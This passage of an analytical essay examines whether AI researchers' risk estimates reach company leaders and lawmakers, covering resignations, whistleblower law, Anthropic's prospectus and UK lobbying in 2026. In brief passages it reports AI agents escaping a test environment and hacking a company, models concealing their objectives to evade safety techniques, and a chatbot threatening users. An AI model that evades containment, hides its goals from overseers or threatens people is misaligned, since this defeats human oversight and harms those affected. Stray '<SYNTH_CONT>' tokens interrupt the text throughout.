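The next dispute concerned jobs and the economy, where AI companies' findings may influence governments more directly. Four people told WIRED in 2025 that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

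OpenAI denied the charge and said it had only expanded the scope of the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo, writing that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects but that a company that puts AI into the world must also "build the solutions".

Kwon's position is reasonable, but it could act as a filter. If researchers had to offer a solution before publishing a finding about job losses, but not before publishing one about time saved, the bad news would come out later and less often. The team published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. That estimate may well be right. To tell whether OpenAI was being selective, an outsider would need a list of the studies its economists finished but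 didn't publish.

The team's place in the company gave some reason to suspect bias. Its head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose background is in political damage control. In Prendergast's model of "yes men", employees slant their reports towards what their supervisor believes. When the supervisor's job is to defend the company, the slant is probably towards good news.

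Cunningham lost his post but soon joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kwon's reply shows that Cunningham's warning reached OpenAI's leadership. Policymakers learned of it only because people leaked it to a journalist, and they still haven't seen whatever research prompted it.

In a similar, earlier case, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. If he was right about the leadership, they had already heard the bad news, and the limits affected only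 what outsiders could learn.

OpenAI parted from Brundage on friendly terms and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence, or appear to. Stock analysts are in a similar position when they depend on a company's managers for information.

Board members could face this kind of pressure too. According to Meyer, Altman berated Helen Toner in 2023, when she was an OpenAI director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

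### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 differed from the other cases because the company largely agreed with him. Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In posts on X, he wrote that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

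Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. He posted that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

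Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about far more capable systems that could emerge once AI helps build its successors. An official deciding whether to restrict today's products would need to know this distinction, but the "greater than 10%" figure is easier to remember.

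A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also said it wanted the industry to agree on a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. It didn't dispute Hubinger's figure in that statement. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the technology blogger paddo, Dario Amodei said on CNN five days after the resignation that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and needed to slow down.

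There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Coxon or Hubinger. Hubinger kept his job. Coxon gave up his unvested equity by resigning, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. He later gave national television interviews.

Other people with similar fears were gaining influence at the time. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

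These examples suggest that stating a high estimate doesn't always damage a career in AI. However, Hubinger and Christiano are senior specialists who would be hard to replace, and Anthropic had advertised its concern about safety for years. A junior engineer at a company that dismisses the risk could fare much worse. It is also too early to look for subtler disadvantages, because Hubinger made his remark less than three months ago. Hong and Kubik needed years of job records to find that brokerage houses rewarded optimists without clearly punishing pessimists.

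Coxon's most relevant claim about filtering was that executives express milder fears in public than in private. Nobody can check this directly, because he named no one and the conversations were private. It seems doubtful as a description of Amodei, who had already given his 25% figure in an interview. According to Axios, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also said, days before the resignation, that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. But Coxon wrote about "many executives and senior researchers", and the few who give interviews about extinction may be the least inclined to soften their views.

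Coxon thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted most of the warning but rejected that remedy. As paddo points out, he wrote in an essay published four days after the resignation that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Someone who judges a filter by whether decisions change would wrongly conclude that the estimate never reached him.

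### The charge of fear marketing

Sceptics suspected Anthropic's employees of trying to raise the company's valuation, which could reach $2 trillion in a share sale weeks away, or to bring in regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with. If that's why employees speak up, the upward filter applies, and officials hear high estimates because those estimates help the business.

paddo reports one fact that made people suspicious. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive that quoted Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. That shows that Coxon planned his publicity, as people who want a message to spread usually do. It doesn't show that Anthropic had any part in it.

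Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a fair answer to the simplest version of the charge that such warnings are marketing, although his OpenAI equity could in principle gain value if people generally believe AI is powerful. Hubinger's post is also odd as marketing, because he wrote that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. That admission would presumably put investors off, even if they may like to hear that the product is powerful.

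The charge is more plausible for companies than for individual researchers. A company can sincerely believe in a danger and also notice that talking about it attracts customers, recruits and friendly regulators. Its executives then have less reason to correct an estimate that is too high. But such talk also creates problems for the company. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* reports that Anthropic's calls for caution had already angered the White House in 2025.

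Suspicion about a forecaster's motives changes which estimates officials take seriously, although even a proven motive wouldn't show that an estimate was wrong. One reason Brundage gave for moving to a non-profit was that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. Current employees see the newest systems, but outsiders discount what they say. Former employees may be more credible, but what they know about the company's models soon goes out of date.

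### A warning to investors

Anthropic published its prospectus for the share sale on 26 October 2026. It had more reason to be careful there than in an interview, since investors in the United States can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus. Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't apply appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

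The sentence contains no probability and no date, so it isn't a risk estimate. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic's own leaders share the concern. Here is how people at the company described the danger to different audiences:

| Source | Audience | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Interviewers | 10–25% | No date |
| Hubinger | Users of X | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Marks | Users of X | "Could" happen | Possibly the next few years |
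| Prospectus | Investors and regulators | "Could" happen without appropriate safeguards | No date |

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's range, based on his public statements. These people weren't all describing quite the same harm, but the most formal document has the mildest wording, and the condition about safeguards softens it further. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its safeguards are "incomplete" and may fail. Readers have to combine the two passages to get anything close to Hubinger's view.

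Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. But lawyers write this way about most risks and rarely give probabilities for them, so the wording may reflect habit more than a decision to hide what executives believe.

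In more specific passages, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also wrote that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. An official could learn more from these admissions than from the sentence about extinction, because they describe problems that someone could investigate now.

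Readers may struggle to find the warning about a possible end to civilisation among dozens of pages on competition, leases and computing contracts. The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's (now Meta's) when it went public. The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to mention every danger but doesn't require them to rank dangers by importance.

Anthropic also told investors that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could harm the business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with employees' visas, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company expects to keep speaking out anyway. In this case a whole company risks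 being penalized for delivering bad news, and that risk works against the supposed benefits of fear marketing.

It is hard to tell how severe the penalty is for giving a high estimate of AI risk. The prospectus lists political backlash for the same legal reason it lists every other risk, so the listing doesn't show how large the penalty is. Anthropic's worst conflict with the government, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That conflict was about limits on a customer's use of the models, so it shouldn't count as a penalty for a high estimate.

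### Why some warnings spread

Coxon's warning reached far more people than similar ones from colleagues who had worked on safety for longer. Lichtenberg compares three resignations:

| Who resigned | From | Main work | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led research on controlling superhuman AI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards | About 1 million in 48 hours |
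| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Training models | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's warning had many times the reach of Leike's, although Leike had led the relevant research and Coxon hadn't worked on alignment, so reach didn't measure merit. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed more than the argument. Opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September most Americans opposed building them quickly. People who were already angry about electricity prices had more reason to share a post attacking AI companies.

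paddo gives more weight to the replies. Earlier leavers had mostly met with silence from their former colleagues, but Hubinger, Samuel Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, confirmed what Coxon had written almost at once. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private once they see others do so.

Such cascades can depend on small differences. Suppose ten colleagues have the same worry. The first will speak alone, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second colleague instead waits for two people to speak, only the first ever does, although the group is just as worried. An executive who counted the voices would think the group was ten times more concerned in the first case than in the second.

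The replies were still better evidence than the post's view count, because Hubinger and Marks knew what their colleagues believed and most people who shared the post didn't. But their agreement only confirms what people at Anthropic think, and those people could all be wrong for the same reasons.

### A letter with over a thousand names

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, staff at several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing let them speak out with less personal sacrifice than resigning. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 people who signed and Nolan more than 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic.

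Signing a letter together reduces the risk to each person. An employer can quietly pass over one critic for promotion, but it can't easily do that to hundreds of people, and a junior researcher takes little risk by signing below a founder's name. Two years earlier, the *Right to Warn* letter had 13 signatories, and those still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Some of the increase must reflect growing concern about AI, and the 2024 letter also criticised employers more directly. Even so, the change suggests it had become much safer for staff to voice concern.

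Like an expert panel's consensus statement, the letter doesn't show how much its signatories' risk estimates differ. The founders' support may also have changed who felt under pressure, since employees who think the danger is exaggerated may hesitate to say so when their company's leaders have signed. Finding out whether this happened would require a confidential survey of people who didn't sign.

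### Rules for raising concerns

Employees can also report concerns without going public. In October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and its staff can use an anonymous hotline. In that month's version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously and said it would not use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. When the Future of Life Institute compared leading AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the other companies' rules would protect employees, though the employees themselves could presumably read them.

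Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

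Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on how they are handling it, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every three months. The requirement to share reports with officers and directors matters most for filtering, because a middle manager can no longer simply keep a warning from them.

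SB 53 would have done little for Coxon or Hubinger, however. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes someone who trains models. It also doesn't specifically protect posts on X. A dangerous test result would fit the law better than a personal estimate that future systems have a 10% chance of killing everyone, which may not count as a specific danger, particularly when the person giving it says the risk from current models is low.

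SB 53 also bars developers themselves from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. In principle, this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. An executive would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

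The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, collects past cases and surveys AI company employees. This evidence is useful for learning what goes wrong when someone reports a problem, but it can't show how often employees hold back. The cases include only people whose stories became known, and employees who distrust their managers are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey.

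### Who leaves, and what reaches the board

All the resignations described here share a selection problem. Leaving is expensive, so the people who do it in protest tend to be unusually worried, unusually well off or both. As a result, pressure that silences most worried experts can still raise the average estimate the public hears. Take the 100 hypothetical experts from the first worked example, whose average estimate was 10.8%. Suppose the penalty for speaking silences everyone except a fifth of those who believe 30%. The public then hears from only four people, who all say 30%, almost three times the true average of the group.

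A minister who knows only about the well-known resignations could overestimate how worried AI researchers are, and one who reads only official statements could underestimate it. Neither would hear much from employees who think the risk is 5%, are troubled by that and keep working. Employees who think the danger is negligible have even less reason to resign and talk to the press.

The cases offer clearer evidence that high estimates of AI risk reach the people in charge. At Anthropic they evidently do, since Amodei holds one himself, and Marks wrote that concern increases with seniority. At OpenAI, Pachocki has called for extreme caution, and Christiano now sits on the board. The leaders of both companies have very likely heard that AI might kill everyone.

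Decision-makers could still miss narrower and more useful estimates. A researcher may find it easy to agree with the chief executive that superintelligence is dangerous in general, but much harder to say that next month's model has a 3% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, because that estimate could delay the release. The resignations don't show how often staff make such specific estimates or what happens to those estimates.

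Anthropic's board structure may make directors more willing to accept high risk estimates. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The directors it appoints have less to lose than shareholders do by accepting a high estimate, but they can act only on what managers and employees tell them. No leading AI company publishes its board's discussions, even after a delay as the Federal Reserve does, so outsiders can't check what the directors heard.

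## Reports from those who brief lawmakers and ministers

Campaigners who brief legislators usually have less to lose than researchers who report to executives, because legislators don't control their pay or promotion. But legislators who repeat campaigners' warnings in public may lose standing with colleagues, voters and party leaders. The most detailed account of how legislators weigh that risk comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

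### Signing a statement about extinction

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings that she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. She met British parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

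García Martínez asked parliamentarians to sign a short statement. Signatories agreed that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should bring in binding rules for the most powerful systems. When ControlAI first showed them the text, staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would "add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

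The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters saw more risk in taking a position. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings, from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50. After that, García Martínez reports, each new signature took less work, as would be expected in a preference cascade. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so.

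Other figures fit her description. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed by mid-May 2025. A year later, lgonza and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the share at 48.5% after more than 160 meetings. If few of the first 70 lawmakers signed after mid-May 2025, about six in ten of those briefed later must have signed. A 48.5% share accounts for fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures ControlAI had by then, so dozens of people apparently signed without a briefing.

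The staffers and MPs who made the prediction seem to have overestimated the social cost of bringing bad news, at least for backbenchers. Their mistake about their colleagues looks like pluralistic ignorance. But more than nine in ten members at Westminster had not signed. It has 650 MPs and hundreds of peers, and 93 of the 125 signatories sat there. Some of the members who didn't sign may have disagreed, and others may have been right about the social cost.

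The wording also made the statement easier to sign. It attributes the warning about extinction to other people, so an MP could defend it without having a view on the probability. García Martínez did this on purpose, because if she told parliamentarians that AI posed an extinction risk, they would ask her to prove it. She instead showed them the list of experts and executives who had said so. The signatures are therefore evidence that lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not that they will give an estimate of their own.

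The count comes from an advocate, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Nobody gave similar parliamentarians a milder statement for comparison, so it's impossible to tell how many declined to sign because of the word. Nor has anyone checked whether signatories later missed out on promotion, which would be a measure of the actual social cost.

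García Martínez names two other causes of the growth, the spread of harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Either could have produced the acceleration without a cascade. The growth may also have slowed, since ControlAI had 125 supporters in early May 2026 and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave "more than 125" at the end of July.

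lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. For instance, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly, but those campaigns had different requests, staff and decades, so they can't stand in for a control group. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose.

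### Plain warnings and embarrassed ones

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates' own embarrassment causes much of the resistance they expect. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame, so officials will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as disreputable if advocates act as though it is. He thinks officials are more likely to take the danger seriously when advocates speak of it as plain and serious.

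Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. The guests had replaced the danger that worried them with one they thought the official would accept. This distorts the message more than understating an estimate would, because the listener never learns that a higher estimate exists.

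Soares also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares also reports that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would yet endorse it publicly. A social cost of delivering bad news would produce this difference between what these politicians said in private and what they were willing to say in public.

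The same evidence can support opposite advice, as it did when Soares argued with a friend about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety measures from AI developers. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, since nobody who expected human extinction would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto doesn't settle which of them was right.

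One reader of Soares's essay objected that the dinner showed which beliefs an official would welcome, not how confidently to express them. The same reader argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as 2023. Someone who puts the risk at 25% also can't honestly adopt the tone of someone who puts it at 90%. A reader with the lower estimate thought a badly planned halt could make matters worse, and so wouldn't simply tell officials that AI development should stop.

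Another reader suggested a compromise in which speakers state the strongest claim they really believe, without apology. Someone whose estimate is 5% might say that a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe is far too high, which would avoid both exaggeration and embarrassment. It is unclear whether this works better than a hedged warning, because Soares's evidence consists of conversations he took part in and endorsements he asked for. An experiment could settle much of this question by having trained speakers give officials the same estimate, some plainly and others apologetically.

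### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

An estimate can also fail to influence policy because officials have good reason to ignore it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that no forecaster can justify a probability of extinction.

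Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the chance of extinction by AI. They can't use past cases, as car insurers do, because nothing like it has ever happened. They also have no reliable theory like the one for large asteroids, whose risk astronomers can estimate because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and how the frequency falls with size. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of AI experts gave a chance of extinction of at least 12%, while a quarter of superforecasters gave one close to zero.

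A good record on other questions wouldn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and write *ε* for that 1% floor. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction *ε* of events. On those, the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, separates them by an amount of order *ε*, so the average gap over all events is of order *ε*². Luck in an average of *N* scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, and it falls below the gap only when

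$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the figure is about a trillion. Nobody could detect the exaggeration from a real forecaster's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the errors are probably overestimates, because AI researchers are self-selected and a high p(doom) can signal commitment within the AI safety community. They add that the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so cautious forecasters may lean high. But a forecaster who understates a small risk without going to zero is nearly as hard to catch as one who overstates it. The average penalty for saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% is only about twice the penalty for saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Track records would therefore not reveal moderate shading in either direction.

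They accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because people who want to restrict AI are relying on high estimates and so should carry the burden of proof. This is a defensible principle of government, but an official who follows it will check only the high estimates for bias.

A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

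### When a standard of proof becomes a filter

Politicians use a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both and argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

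Their reason is that some harms leave evidence much sooner than others. Fraud happens every day, so researchers can count it. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening in ten years (0.98¹⁰), so an official who demands past cases will probably see none until it is too late. This standard makes forecasts of rare, severe harms less likely to get through, even if the official applies it honestly to every claim.

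Companies also control much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Common legal advice can also keep a risk estimate from being written down. One guide for companies warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help an opposing lawyer win a case. A firm that follows this advice will have fewer written warnings to pass on, and it may truthfully tell a regulator who asks for its internal estimates that none exist.

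Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. Ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but it strengthens the case for requirements that would reduce it. In February 2025 they listed 15 such measures and judged that Britain had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

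Reporting rules have drawbacks, and critics fear they lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept many of these measures, because information about AI systems is useful even if extinction is very unlikely. The two sides disagree most about onerous restrictions, where someone has to bear the burden of proof.

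### Estimates with no policy attached, and lawmakers who never heard them

In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that forecasters of AI progress have often been right about the general direction, but that almost nobody works out what their predictions imply for political strategy. For example, he thinks advocates in 2023 could have foreseen that AI would become economically valuable, that governments would then lose interest in safety, and that limits based on computing power would soon be out of date. He wants each organisation to bet on one specific forecast and prepare for it. A group that expects job losses first would build alliances with trade unions now, so that it had credibility when the losses came.

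Leicht mostly discusses forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but his complaint applies even more to p(doom). A minister can't tell from a 10% chance of extinction whether to fund research, license developers or negotiate a treaty. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since mentioned possible actions earlier in her briefings.

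Many lawmakers have never seen the estimates of AI risk. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed up to May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers had none. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for". A lawmaker who believes this has no reason to look for risk estimates, and can miss them even if nobody suppresses them.

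Ministers hear from a different group of people. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one with anyone else. The two writers don't treat this as proof of undue influence, since ministers are supposed to meet companies, and some companies warn about AI themselves. But a company that briefs a minister on the danger also has a product to sell, and few independent experts were there to correct it if it overstated or understated that danger.

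### September 2026

British ministers had almost certainly heard the warnings about AI by the autumn of 2026. The government was already responding to accidents before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

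On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He also cited government tests showing that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Incidents and test results like these meet the standard of proof that extinction forecasts do not meet, which may be why they reached a ministerial statement so quickly.

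A week after Coxon's resignation, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this wasn't the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government had received both the warning and a proposed policy, so neither Leicht's explanation nor ignorance of the warning accounts for the refusal. Ministers may have doubted the estimates, or believed them and thought a British ban would do little while companies abroad carried on.

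Parliament showed more interest. It invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*) and summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). By the end of the month Narayan was urging countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*), advice a minister could give whether he put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 20%.

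*Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, who had disagreed about AI, backed the same bill. Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. The article credits Evan Hubinger's quick public support for Coxon, but Coxon's resignation can't have started the movement, because members of both parties had already introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. None of the more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress became law, according to the article.

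In October, a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee saw a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). An AI could plot and fail, so this isn't a 5% chance of catastrophe. The estimate reached the MPs secondhand, and they couldn't question the employee about it.

### How officials respond to good and bad news

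Officials who hear an estimate may still give it too little weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, aid workers and researchers, many of them at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants predicted the effects of aid programmes and then saw results that were better or worse than expected. They changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

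If officials treat AI risk the same way, their beliefs will skew low even when every estimate reaches them unaltered. Suppose two ministers both put a risk at 10%, and each would move halfway towards a lower estimate but only a quarter of the way towards a higher one. One hears an estimate of 0% and drops to 5%. The other hears 20% and rises to 12.5%. The two estimates average 10%, but the ministers' beliefs now average 8.75%. Aid programmes are a distant comparison, though, because officials usually hope a programme works, whereas an official whose agency would gain money or powers from a serious AI threat may not see a high estimate as bad news.

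Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information about public services and found that they interpreted it to suit their existing attitudes. The researchers expected this bias to shrink as they added evidence, but it grew. A long dossier on AI risk could therefore strengthen a minister's existing view, whether sceptical or worried.

Officials sometimes act on research. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters. The mayors had lacked this information, as García Martínez's parliamentarians had, and it came with a cheap policy they could adopt at once, a step Leicht finds missing in AI. The evidence also came from repeated trials, which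 aren't possible for extinction.

Officials' own beliefs about AI risk are mostly unknown. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Nobody seems to have published a survey in which ministers or national legislators gave a probability for a defined AI catastrophe. Such a survey would show whether officials who resist regulation think a catastrophe is unlikely or just object to the proposed remedies.

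Interpreting officials' estimates also requires knowing what they think their numbers mean. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), the probability she gave to an AI catastrophe, was only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

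## Designs for collecting candid estimates

Experts may keep quiet about a high estimate of AI risk because they fear for their jobs, or because they assume that everyone else has good reason to be calm. A promise of secrecy could ease the fear but does little to change the assumption. Researchers have developed several ways of asking for estimates that address different reasons for holding back.

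### Private estimates before discussion

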